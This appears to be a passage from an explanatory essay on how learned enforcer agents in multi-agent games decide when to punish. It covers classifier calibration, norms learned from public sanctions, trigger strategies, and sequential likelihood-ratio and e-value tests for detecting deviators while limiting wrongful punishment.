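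With the berry game's payoffs, the same rejections would make sanctioning unprofitable. If the verifier confirmed only half of the sanctions on true violators, sanctioning a certain violator would earn 17.5 points on average, less than the 20 points the enforcer loses by sanctioning. Developers used to noisy rewards working well in ordinary training could easily miss this. Raising the bonus to 50 would make those sanctions worthwhile, with a break-even posterior of 0.78 if *f* is 0.05. But if the developer later improved the verifier to confirm 95% of violations, the same bonus would lower the threshold to 0.39, and the enforcer would profit from sanctioning some agents that were probably innocent.

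## Enforcers that learn what counts as a violation

Köster and colleagues programmed the taboos into the berry game and visibly marked agents that broke one. Many groups have no written rules and no such marks. An enforcer that joins one of these groups must infer what counts as a violation from the sanctions it sees, so its judgement of a new case depends on how well other agents judged earlier ones.

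### The Classifier Norm Model

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues trained agents to learn what counts as a violation. Their design, the Classifier Norm Model, has no built-in definition of a violation. An act counts as one only if the group has sanctioned similar acts before.

Agents can "zap" each other with a short-range beam. Whenever one agent has another in range, the simulation records what the potential punisher saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval. Every agent can read all these records, including those of encounters it did not witness.

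Each agent uses the records to train its own classifier. This neural network takes a single image and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the group is to punish the agent in view. One image can be enough because agents change colour depending on the work they last did. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to a child who has stolen a cookie and still has chocolate on their face.

An agent that fires gains α points if its own classifier gives a score of at least 0.5 and loses β points if the score is lower. Not firing earns nothing. The network that chooses the agent's actions also receives the classifier's score, rounded to yes or no, so it has the information to predict whether firing will gain or lose points. Training maximizes the sum of these points and the points the agent earns in the game itself.

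### Results in two games

In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the larger its share of the field, so the group does best by planting only one. Half of the agents earn double for red berries and the other half for green, so they disagree about which colour to plant. All would rather eat than plant. Agents take on the colour they last planted and may turn grey when they eat, so a grey agent is usually a free-rider. In Clean Up with Startup Problem, agents earn a point for each apple, and apples grow best if the group concentrates on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. In both games, a first hit freezes the target for 25 steps. A second hit soon after takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for another 25 steps.

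Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the pollution game 10 times, and compared the results with those of agents that had no reward for following a classifier. Groups with the classifier earned a higher collective return in both games. That return includes the points agents lost when punished but leaves out the α and β terms. In the berry game, the most common colour came to fill more than half the field on average.

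The groups improved without punishing less. The number of zaps per episode stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the pollution game, so the improvement must have come from a change in how agents used the beam. In the berry game, agents became more likely to zap free-riders than to zap agents planting the dominant colour.

Some zaps in the records also had nothing to do with disapproval, since an agent can freeze a rival to get at its berries. The classifier's labels don't separate these motives. Chance also affected the outcomes. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers, and one group eventually went back to free-riding.

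Innocent agents also adapted to the risk of punishment. Once most of the field was one colour, cooperative agents had little left to replant, so they turned grey when they ate and looked like free-riders. In an early version of the game, agents learned to recolour berries rapidly to avoid being mistaken for free-riders. The researchers stopped this wasteful work by making agents less likely to turn grey as one colour took over. In the pollution game, they let agents eat 20 apples before turning grey. Both changes made grey a more accurate sign of a violation without changing the enforcers' threshold.

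### The standard of proof in the reward

In the main runs, β was twice α (α = 0.2 and β = 0.4 in the berry game, α = 1 and β = 2 in the pollution game). If a perfect verifier determined the rewards and penalties, the break-even posterior would be β/(α + β), or 2/3, which is stricter than preponderance of the evidence.

But the model has no verifier. The agent's own score determines the reward, so a shot at a score of 0.51 earns the full bonus and a shot at 0.49 incurs the full penalty. The table compares the two arrangements for α = 1 and β = 2, treating the score as an accurate probability.

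| Classifier score | Average payment with a perfect verifier | Payment in the Classifier Norm Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.8 | −2 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | +1 |
| 0.7 | +0.1 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +0.7 | +1 |

At a score of 0.6, the model rewards a sanction that the 2/3 standard would forbid. Changing α or β changes how strongly agents follow their classifiers, but the threshold in the reward stays at 0.5. To set the threshold at 2/3, a designer would have to move the cut-off itself or replace the two fixed reward amounts with α*s* − β(1 − *s*), where *s* is the score.

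Vinitsky and colleagues tested how much the ratio matters by setting both α and β to 0.9 in ten runs of the pollution game. With a verifier, this would have lowered the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. In their model, it instead made the penalty smaller than the value of an apple. An agent that zaps a rival against its classifier's advice and gets one extra apple as a result gains 0.1 points overall. With β at 2, it would lose a point. The collective return fell slightly but stayed above that of agents without a classifier, so in this game the benefit doesn't depend on the penalty exceeding the value of an apple.

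Agents faced the same temptation in the main runs of the berry game. The penalty was 0.4 points and a berry was worth 1 or 2, so agents could profit from zapping an innocent rival whenever it got them a berry they would otherwise have missed.

### What a score of 0.5 means

A cut-off on a score is a standard of proof only if the score is an accurate probability. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, calls a classifier *calibrated* if roughly a fraction *p* of the cases to which it assigns probability *p* are positive. If an enforcer's classifier is calibrated, about 80% of the acts it scores at 0.8 are violations.

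The scores in the Classifier Norm Model are probably not calibrated, even as predictions of what the group will punish. According to the appendix of the paper, each training step uses 32 zaps and 1,024 occasions when an agent held fire. The training loss averages the error within each group and then adds the two averages, so the few zaps count as much as all the other cases together. A classifier that minimizes this loss gives each scene a score of

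*f*₁ / (*f*₁ + *f*₀),

where *f*₁ is how common the scene is among zaps and *f*₀ is how common it is among the other cases. This is the probability that Bayes' rule would give if agents fired at half of their opportunities. When they fire less often, the score is too high. A score of 0.5 then means only that agents fire in this scene as often as they do on average.

| Share of opportunities at which agents fire | Real chance of a zap at a score of 0.5 | Score at which the real chance is 0.5 |
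|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3% | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The paper's main text gives a simpler loss without this balancing, under which a score of 0.5 would mean an even chance. If the researchers trained as the appendix describes, the reward's nominal threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a much lower probability.

The problem could exist even with a high accuracy figure. Vinitsky and colleagues report that *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on zaps and the accuracy on other cases, rose above 0.9. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of each group correctly, and agents zap at 3% of their opportunities. Agents would then have zapped in only 22% of the scenes it marks as punishable.

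Engineers often balance training data when one outcome is rare. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) summarizes how this affects predicted probabilities. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues found that logistic regression models strongly overestimated the probability of the rare outcome after balancing. Moving the decision threshold instead improved the tradeoff between false positives and false negatives just as much.

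The size of the distortion depends on the method. Liu measured it in classifiers made of decision trees, using the *expected calibration error*. This measure groups cases into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's average score and its actual share of positives, weighting each bin by its number of cases. Discarding cases from the more common class until the classes were equal raised the error from 0.052 to 0.186, while reweighting the loss raised it only to 0.058. The agents' classifier in the zapping games is a neural network whose loss has the same form as that of logistic regression, so the larger distortion seems more likely there.

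Language models that judge conduct can also be badly calibrated. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine models that screen users' requests and chatbots' answers for harmful content. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4 percentage points for requests and 11.4 for answers, and several models gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. On requests designed to get past safeguards, one model had an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9 points. The F1 score combines the share of harmful requests a model catches with the share of its flags that are right. A developer therefore can't infer good calibration from good classification, though newer models may be better calibrated.

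A classifier can have a low average calibration error and still be poorly calibrated at the threshold for punishment. Suppose it gives 900 acts a 0.05 probability of being violations, and 5% of them are. It gives another 100 acts a probability of 0.9, but only 70 are violations. The expected calibration error is just 0.02, yet if an enforcer sanctions acts that score 0.9, only 70% of the acts it sanctions will be violations.

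The usual way to correct miscalibrated scores is to set aside cases with known outcomes and learn from them how scores correspond to actual frequencies. In Liu's experiments, this reduced the calibration error of one kind of balanced model from 0.061 to 0.021. But in the Classifier Norm Model, the only known outcomes are other agents' zaps. Recalibration would give an accurate probability that the group punishes an act, but the group may have been punishing the wrong acts.

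### Mistakes that become evidence

In the Classifier Norm Model, every zap becomes a training example, including mistaken ones. Suppose agents have 1,000 opportunities to zap agents that plant green berries and 1,000 to zap agents that plant blue ones. By chance, they zap green planters 33 times and blue planters 27 times. With balanced training, an ideal classifier gives green planters a score of 0.52 and blue planters 0.47. The reward is now positive for zapping green planters and negative for zapping blue ones, so the next set of records will show a larger difference.

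This fits what Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect, in which groups magnify weak patterns in their early, random punishments. It also suggests that balancing may be useful because, without it, both scores would be about 0.03, every zap would incur the penalty, and the group might never establish a norm. The low standard of proof helps a norm start, but it also makes the content of the norm depend on chance.

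Records of human sanctions contain many mistakes too. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) cites empirical studies in which many sanctions came from errors, delayed responses or blind revenge. Such a sanction harms its target and can also mislead everyone who learns of it. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues that sanctions influence behaviour largely by signalling to people who see or hear about them what is normal.

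Shared records make such errors harder to notice. Sixteen classifiers that learned from the same zaps may all agree that green planters deserve punishment, but their agreement adds little evidence because they would all have learned the same mistake. Vinitsky and colleagues also trained agents that learned only from sanctions they had observed themselves. These groups earned more than groups without classifiers but less than groups with public records. Private observation gives each agent fewer examples, which probably makes its estimate of the norm noisier.

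### The collapse when learning continued

In their main experiments, Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers after a fixed number of steps (50 million in the pollution game). When they let the classifiers keep learning in that game, the collective return rose sharply early in training and then quickly declined. They offer two explanations but could not establish which is right.

One explanation is noise. Free-riding declines quickly, but agents still occasionally fire at random as they explore. More and more of these shots hit cooperative agents, and the classifier learns to recommend punishing them. The other explanation is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses an ability that its training no longer exercises. Once free-riding becomes rare, the classifier gets few examples of it and stops identifying it as something the group punishes. Free-riding can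 then return.

Balanced training, which gives zapped and unzapped encounters equal total weight, would make the noise explanation more plausible. Suppose agents zap free-riders in 40% of encounters and cooperators in 2%. An ideal classifier trained this way gives cooperators a score of 0.25 when a tenth of encounters involve free-riders, 0.46 when a hundredth do, and 0.50 when none do. The score rises because cooperators make up a growing share of those zapped, even though agents still zap them at the same 2% rate. At 0.50, agents get a reward for zapping cooperators. With an unbalanced loss, the score would stay at 0.02.

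The records of zaps could help to distinguish whether noise or forgetting caused the collapse. If noise caused it, the records should show that zaps on cooperators became more frequent before the return fell. If forgetting caused it, they should show that agents failed to zap free-riders when free-riders reappeared.

Freezing the classifier avoids the collapse in either case, but it also keeps any mistakes the classifier has made by then. Its scores still reflect a period when free-riding was more common.

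### Successful deterrence weakens the evidence

When violations become rarer, an enforcer's flags are more likely to be wrong, even if its detector is reliable and the rule is fixed. The detector that flags 90% of violations and 5% of innocent acts gives a posterior of 0.82 after a flag when the base rate is 20%. If enforcement works and the base rate drops to 2%, then out of 1,000 acts the detector flags 18 of the 20 violations and 49 of the 980 innocent acts. The posterior after a flag falls to 18/67, or 0.27.

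If the enforcer continues to sanction every flagged act, the wrongful share of its sanctions rises from 18% to 73%. If it follows the preponderance standard and keeps updating its estimate of the base rate, it stops acting on flags. Agents that obeyed only because they feared punishment may then start breaking the rule again. Once the base rate passes 5.3%, a flag is again enough to justify a sanction. An enforcer with this detector and no other evidence therefore can't hold violations at 2% by sanctions alone while meeting even the preponderance standard. Under the 10-to-1 standard, it couldn't act on a flag until the base rate exceeded 36%.

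Catching more violations would barely help. At a 2% base rate, even if the detector flagged every violation, the posterior probability that a flagged act is a violation would rise only to 0.29. To restore it to 0.82, the detector would have to reduce the share of innocent acts it flags from 5% to about 0.4%.

A classifier that stopped learning when the base rate was 20% would still output 0.82 for these acts. If the enforcer knows the new base rate, it can correct the score by multiplying the old posterior odds, 4.5, by the new prior odds, 2/98, and dividing by the old prior odds, 1/4. This gives odds of 0.37, or a probability of 0.27.

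The share of flagged acts gives an estimate of the new base rate. If the detector flags 6.7% of all acts, the base rate is (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. This works only while the detector's two error rates stay the same. They may change, because the agents that still break the rule could be the ones best at avoiding detection.

### Doubt about the rule itself

An enforcer can know exactly what an agent did and still be unsure whether any rule forbids it. Bayesian methods treat each possible rule as a hypothesis and update its probability as evidence comes in. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that learn rules this way by watching how others behave. Their experiments include no sanctions, so they test only how well the agents infer rules.

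A newcomer watches three experienced agents for 300 steps in a simulated orchard, where agents own territory and a river needs regular cleaning. It considers 68 possible rules, such as a ban on taking apples from someone else's land. The newcomer assumes that the others pursue their own interests within a shared set of rules. If an agent passes up an apple that it would have benefited from eating, the newcomer raises its estimate of how likely the rules against eating that apple are.

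Every rule starts with a probability of 0.05, and the newcomer adopts it when that reaches 0.95. The odds have to rise from 1:19 to 19:1, so the evidence has to be 361 times more likely if the rule exists than if it doesn't. Most of the rules that the newcomer adopted did not exist, even though this standard seems demanding. When the experienced agents followed five rules, the newcomer had found 83% of them on average by the end, but 32% of the rules it adopted were real, or roughly four real rules and nine false ones. When the experienced agents followed a single rule, 6% of the adopted rules were real.

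With calibrated probabilities, at least 95% of the adopted rules should have been real. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan trace the errors to the newcomer's assumptions. The experienced agents kept the river fairly clean, so the newcomer never saw anyone move while it was more than 55% polluted, and inferred a rule against moving above that level. It also updated each rule as if no other existed, so the same behaviour counted as full evidence for several overlapping rules. It underestimated one real rule, the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, and the newcomer gave the duty an average probability of only 0.4.

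Some of the false rules would do little harm if an agent enforced them. If cleaners must clean the river whenever it is more than 30% polluted, an enforcer that believes the limit is 40% will punish only real violations. But an enforcer that believes in the ban on moving would punish innocent agents. A newcomer that obeys this ban gives up some of its own opportunities, while one that enforces it harms others, so it makes sense to require more evidence for enforcing a rule than for following it.

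Beliefs about rules can also reinforce themselves without any punishment. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan grouped three newcomers without any experienced agents. Each newcomer tried out rules it thought might exist, and the others took its behaviour as evidence that those rules were real. The groups converged on shared rules, many of which served no purpose, such as a ban on moving while facing east.

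Language models have trouble inferring rules even when every sanction is correct. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed models in simulated communities, each with one of 50 arbitrary hidden rules. Every violation, and nothing else, drew an immediate public sanction. After 200 steps of learning, the models had to complete new tasks without breaking the rule. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of episodes in a familiar layout. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when told the rule, so its main difficulty was learning the rule rather than following it.

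The models learned most from sanctions on their own acts, less from sanctions on others, and almost nothing from acts that went unpunished. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within a certain distance of members of another group. It saw others make 173 such moves unpunished, but kept the belief until it received a sanction itself. Li and colleagues did not let the models punish anyone, but an enforcer that learned the same way would keep punishing acts that the community allows.

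The more violations other enforcers miss, the less an unpunished act should count as evidence that no rule forbids it. In *NormGym* they miss none, so a single unpunished move was enough to refute the model's belief. If they miss half of all violations at random and never punish innocent acts, each unpunished act halves the odds that a rule forbids it, and ten reduce the odds about a thousandfold.

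## Collecting evidence over time before punishing

An enforcer that watches an agent for many rounds gathers more evidence but has more chances to punish it wrongly. If each round carries an independent 5% chance of a wrongful sanction, an innocent agent has a 99% chance of suffering at least one in 100 rounds, since 1 − 0.95^100 = 0.994. To keep that chance at 5%, the enforcer would need an error rate of about 0.05% per round over 100 rounds and 0.005% over 1,000. In a game with no fixed end, no constant error rate above zero is low enough to keep it there.

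The errors accumulate because the enforcer judges each round separately. An enforcer avoids this if it computes a single posterior probability of guilt from the whole record, using an accurate base rate and likelihoods. A posterior of 0.95 then means the same in round 300 as in round 3, and at most 5% of the agents sanctioned at that threshold are innocent. Few enforcers know the base rate that accurately, so most methods for repeated games treat innocence as a null hypothesis and limit how often innocent agents are punished.

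### Trigger strategies and noisy signals

Players in a repeated game can sustain cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating once somebody cheats. In the harshest version, *grim trigger*, a single defection ends cooperation forever. This works when players can see each other's actions, but if the signals are noisy, an accident can set off the punishment.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed this problem for a cartel. The firms agree to restrict output but can't observe each other's production. They see only the market price, which falls when a member secretly overproduces or when demand is weak. If the price drops below a trigger level, all the firms start a price war for a fixed period and then return to the agreement.

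In equilibrium no firm cheats, because the threat of a price war makes cheating unprofitable. Every price war therefore follows weak demand and punishes innocent firms, and the firms can work this out. The posterior probability of a violation is zero, so under the cost rule the war is a mistake. But if firms called off price wars for that reason, cheating would become profitable again. They choose the trigger price for its effect on future conduct, so it doesn't correspond to any standard of proof.

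Returning to cooperation limits the damage from false alarms, but people may not do it. In *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, a laboratory test of the theory, permanent price wars described the players' behaviour better than temporary ones.

### A threshold on accumulated reward

*Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) describes an early learned enforcer with an explicit threshold. The agent ignores its partner's actions and tracks only its own total reward. It cooperates while that total stays above the threshold and punishes by switching to selfish play when the total falls below it.

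The agent learns both ways of playing before the game. To learn the cooperative policy, it trains with a copy of itself and each agent receives the sum of both rewards. To learn the selfish policy, each receives only its own reward. The agent then simulates many games between two cooperators, and many in which it cooperates with a selfish partner. At time *t* the threshold is

*T*(*t*) = (1 − α) *C*(*t*) + α *D*(*t*),

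where *C*(*t*) is the *q*-th percentile of its total reward in the games with a cooperator and *D*(*t*) is its average total in the games with a selfish partner.

Suppose that after some number of steps, the agent has earned less than 90 points in 10% of simulated games with a cooperator and an average of 50 points in games with a selfish partner. With *q* = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 50 = 88 points. A higher *q* raises the threshold, so the agent catches defectors sooner but punishes more cooperators. A higher α lowers the threshold towards the average earned with a selfish partner, which makes the agent more lenient.

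If α is zero, a partner that cooperates exactly as in the simulations has probability *q* of leaving the agent below the threshold at any given moment. This makes *q* a false positive rate, which is different from the chance that a punished partner is innocent.

The agent checks its total at every step, so the chance that a cooperator ever triggers punishment is higher than the chance at any one step. The increase is smaller than it would be if the checks were independent, because the total carries over from step to step. The agent also resumes cooperating once its total climbs back above the threshold. A partner can speed this up by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize". They prove that with a suitable fixed threshold on average reward, an agent eventually stops punishing a partner that keeps cooperating. The proof assumes that the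 long-run average reward for any pair of policies doesn't depend on how the game started.

They tested the method in Fishery, where two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish appear on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so a cooperator leaves young fish for its partner. With *q* = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the agent's total stayed mostly above the threshold when both agents cooperated, but was soon mostly below it when the partner was selfish. In actual matches, the agents kept cooperating with cooperators and quickly stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

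### When harm arrives late

An enforcer that judges by outcomes has to wait for them, and Peysakhovich and Lerer showed how this can be a problem in a version of the video game Pong. When an agent scores, it gains 1 point and its partner loses 2, so the two do best together if neither tries to score. In a risky version, the partner loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses nothing. The average loss is the same, but the partner may see no sign of it for a long time. If a selfish agent scores five times, there is a 59% chance that its partner has lost nothing.

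They compared the method with approximate Markov tit-for-tat, an earlier design that watches the partner's actions. It estimates how much the partner expects to gain from each deviation and adds up these gains. Once the sum passes a limit, it defects for long enough to cancel them. In the table, safety is what a strategy earns against a selfish partner, minus what a selfish agent would earn against that partner. The incentive is how much more the partner earns by cooperating than by playing selfishly.

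| Strategy | Safety, ordinary Pong | Safety, risky Pong | Incentive, ordinary Pong | Incentive, risky Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −18.4 | −23.6 | −12.3 | −12.8 |
| Threshold on own reward | −4.6 | −12.2 | 3.3 | −5.7 |
| Tit-for-tat on actions | −5.2 | −3.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, the simpler method does about as well as the one that uses observed actions. In risky Pong, it loses much more to defectors, and defecting against it becomes profitable. These games lasted 1,000 steps, and a longer game would have given the threshold more time to work. But the harm done before detection still matters, and the long-run guarantee would never apply to a defector that moves on to a new partner after each game.

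Because this agent judges by outcomes, it also punishes bad luck. It cannot distinguish a partner that picked a fair gamble and got an unfair result from one that picked an unfair gamble. When Rand and Fudenberg let people in a noisy repeated game see each other's intentions, most players ignored outcomes, and people cooperated about as much as in games without noise. An enforcer that can observe actions or plans has good reason to use them, though watching actions takes more computation and is impossible in a game like Fishery.

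### A likelihood ratio that grows with the record

Suppose a rule requires an agent to cooperate in 90% of rounds, with the other 10% left for legitimate exceptions, and a deviator cooperates in only 60%. A single defection is weak evidence of deviation, and an enforcer that used grim trigger would have a 90% chance of punishing an innocent agent within 22 rounds.

The enforcer can instead keep a running likelihood ratio, which starts at 1. Each cooperation multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or 2/3, and each defection multiplies it by 0.4/0.1, or 4. With a threshold of 20, the enforcer punishes after three defections in the first five rounds, four in the first ten or five in the first 14. Cooperation lowers the ratio, so a defection is less likely to trigger punishment after a good record.

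A threshold of 20 limits the chance of ever punishing an innocent agent to 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. Each round, an innocent agent's ratio shrinks to two thirds of its value with probability 0.9 and quadruples with probability 0.1, so the average factor is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 4 = 1. The ratio therefore averages 1 after any number of rounds, even if the enforcer stops updating it once it reaches 20. If more than 5% of innocent agents reached 20, their ratios alone would push the average above 1. This is a case of *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939.

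*E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains the idea as a betting game. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that give no advantage if the hypothesis is true. In that case, no betting scheme or choice of when to quit makes a profit on average, so a large fortune is evidence against the hypothesis. An *e-process* is any record of evidence that never goes below zero and, under the null hypothesis, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the observer decides to stop. The running likelihood ratio is one example. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) notes that the error bound holds however often the evidence is checked, so the enforcer can check it after every round without weakening the bound.

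The true error rate can be lower than the 5% bound. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that it depends on whether the process overshoots the threshold. In this example, each defection quadruples the ratio, which usually jumps well past the threshold of 20, and the actual chance of ever punishing an innocent agent is about 2.8%.

### Test-then-Punish

In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) built this kind of evidence into a strategy for repeated games. The players agree in advance how often each of them should take each action. Everyone sees the actions but not the probabilities behind them, so a single action reveals a deviation only if the agreement rules that action out. The null hypothesis for each player is that they are following the agreement. When a test rejects it, all the players permanently switch to a punishment, an equilibrium of the one-round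 game that leaves nobody better off than the agreement did.

The likelihood ratio in the example assumes that a deviator cooperates in exactly 60% of rounds. If the real figure were 80%, the ratio would drift downwards, and nearly half of such deviators would escape punishment forever. In fact, this test only reliably catches agents that defect in more than about 23% of rounds. Capitaine and colleagues avoid choosing a figure by estimating it from the agent's own record. After each round, they multiply the evidence by

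(estimated probability of the action) / (agreed probability of the action).

The estimate uses only earlier rounds and adds one imaginary observation of each possible action, so with two actions it starts at one half. An agent that defects in the first round multiplies the evidence by 0.5/0.1 = 5. The estimated probability of defection then rises to 2/3, and a second defection multiplies the evidence by 6.7, for a total of 33. Two defections at the start are therefore enough for punishment at a threshold of 20. But four defections in the first ten rounds give about 8, while the test designed for a 60% deviator gives 22. The enforcer needs more evidence because it doesn't know in advance what kind of deviation to look for.

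Each player needs its own test, and more tests mean more chances of a false alarm. Capitaine and colleagues set the threshold at *N*/γ, where *N* is the number of players and γ is the bound on the total error. With twelve players and a 5% bound, the ratio must reach 240. A false alarm about any one player ends cooperation for all twelve, including those nobody suspects.

The strategy sustains any agreement that gives every player at least the punishment payoff, to within a small error, if the players care enough about the future. They must be more patient when detection is slower, because a deviator keeps its gains until the others catch it. The proof covers only stationary deviations, in which a player departs from the agreement in the first round and keeps the same action probabilities throughout. For a deviation of size ε, the paper gives an upper bound on the average detection time whose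 first term is 10 log(1/γ)/ε². In the example, ε is 0.3 and γ is 0.05, so this term alone is 333 rounds. The theorem guarantees detection, but its bound is far too loose to predict how long detection takes.

Stationarity matters because the test uses the whole history. An agent that behaves well for a long time can later break the rules for longer before the enforcer catches it. In the example, 50 rounds of honest play typically reduce the likelihood ratio to about 0.00001. If the agent then starts cooperating in only 60% of rounds, the enforcer needs about 48 rounds to catch it, compared with 12 without the earlier honest play.

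The second version of Test-then-Punish removes this credit by dividing the game into batches and ignoring earlier batches when testing each new one. At the end of each batch, the players compare how often each action occurred with the agreed frequencies, and they punish permanently if the gap is too large. This version deters any kind of deviation, including clever changes of behaviour over time. It also keeps the threat credible after nearly every history of play, which the first version does not guarantee.

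Testing in batches gives up the lifetime bound on wrongful punishment. Suppose the enforcer in the example punishes an agent that defects at least 13 times in a batch of 50 rounds. It catches about 99% of agents that cooperate 60% of the time at the end of their first full batch of deviation. An innocent agent has only a 0.1% chance of being punished per batch, but that adds up to 5% after 51 batches and 63% after 1,000. Capitaine and colleagues prove that a wrongful punishment eventually happens with probability one, as long as the agreement leaves some randomness in every player's actions and the test isn't too lax. They argue that it happens late enough on average to have little effect on payoffs, but concede that players who care about fairness or dislike risk may prefer the first version.

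An agent that knows the batch rule can exploit it too, by defecting 12 times in every batch, more than twice the expected number, without ever being punished. It can also put the most profitable defections first. The guarantee for the batch test accounts for this by requiring long batches and a small permitted gap. For two players with two actions each and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula in the paper gives batches of about 1.1 million rounds. Both versions are theorems about strategic players, and neither has been tested with trained agents.

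### What a stricter standard costs in delay

A lower error bound protects more innocent agents but gives deviators more time. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove a limit on how favourable this tradeoff can be. Consider any test that punishes an innocent agent with probability at most γ over its lifetime and is certain to catch the deviator eventually. On average, it needs at least

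log(1/γ) / KL

rounds to do so. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount that one round of deviation adds to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In the example it is 0.6 × log(2/3) + 0.4 × log 4, or about 0.311 with natural logarithms.

| Lifetime error bound | Ratio required | Minimum average delay | Posterior if 20% of agents deviate | Posterior if 1% deviate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
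| 5% | 20 | 9.6 rounds | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 100 | 14.8 rounds | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 22.2 rounds | 0.996 | 0.91 |

The likelihood-ratio test takes about two rounds longer than these minimums because of the overshoot. Individual cases also vary widely around the averages. With a threshold of 20, the enforcer catches about a third of deviators within five rounds and 64% within ten, but 13% are still unpunished after 20 rounds.

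Delay grows with the logarithm of the required ratio, so a much stricter standard adds relatively little delay. In the example, each tenfold cut in the error bound adds 7.4 rounds. A deviator commits 0.3 more defections per round than the rule allows, so each tenfold cut lets each deviator commit about two more.

Subtler deviations take much longer to prove. An agent that cooperates in 80% of rounds instead of 90% adds only 0.044 per round to the logarithm of the best possible ratio. A test with a 5% bound needs at least 67 rounds on average to detect it, and one with a 0.1% bound needs 156. Under a strict standard, agents whose conduct is this close to the rule's limit go unpunished for a long time, which may be tolerable because a small deviation does less harm per round.

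As with a single flag, the posterior in the last two columns depends on the base rate, so a lifetime error bound isn't a standard of proof. If only 1% of agents deviate, an agent whose ratio has just reached 20 still has an 83% chance of being innocent. To meet the 10-to-1 threshold of 0.91 in that population, an enforcer needs a lifetime error bound of about 0.1%.

The right bound depends on how much harm a wrongful punishment does. Suppose 20% of agents deviate and punishment stops them. Moving from a 5% bound to a 0.1% bound allows about 3.8 extra defections per deviator and lowers the actual share of innocent agents punished from 2.8% to about 0.06%. The stricter bound is worth the delay if a wrongful punishment does more harm than about 34 defections. A brief suspension probably does less harm than that, but permanent exclusion from a long game could easily do more.

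### Permanent punishment and the chance of error

The best argument for permanent punishment is that it is severe enough to deter violations even when the enforcer rarely uses it. The enforcer can so reserve it for overwhelming evidence, whereas a mild penalty has to be imposed sooner and more often to deter as much. A permanent threat also simplifies the analysis, which doesn't have to cover how cooperation resumes.

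But permanent punishment makes every error last for the rest of the game. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the average innocent agent loses about 28 rounds under the likelihood-ratio test with a threshold of 20, and almost all of that loss falls on the unlucky 2.8%. If the enforcer instead suspends an agent for 20 rounds and then restarts the ratio at 1, the average innocent agent loses about 0.6 rounds. A persistent deviator still spends about 63% of its time suspended, because the enforcer needs about 12 rounds to catch it again each time. On these numbers, permanent punishment is hard to justify unless the harm in those 12 rounds is severe or the threat of repeated suspension fails to deter.

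The error bound also depends on the null hypothesis being right. Capitaine and colleagues assume that a player following the agreement takes each action with exactly the agreed probability, which is less safe to assume in a deployed system. Suppose an agent tries to follow the rule, but a faulty tool makes it cooperate in 85% of rounds instead of 90%. The ceiling on its lifetime risk of punishment rises from 5% to about 20%. If punishment is permanent, the enforcer can't reverse it after someone finds the faulty tool.

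People in noisy games tend to wait before they punish. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, had 384 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in most conditions with a 1 in 8 chance that the computer would reverse a player's move. Where the payoffs could support cooperation, players still cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds right after their partner's first defection, against 13–42% in games without errors. The successful strategies did not punish a first defection, and many of them returned to cooperation after punishing. Some players used a form of grim trigger that waited for two or three defections. Games lasted about eight rounds on average, and a partner that always means to cooperate has a 7% chance of at least three accidental defections in eight rounds. In a game that continues indefinitely, a third accident will eventually happen, so a strategy that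 only counts defections needs some way to discard old ones.

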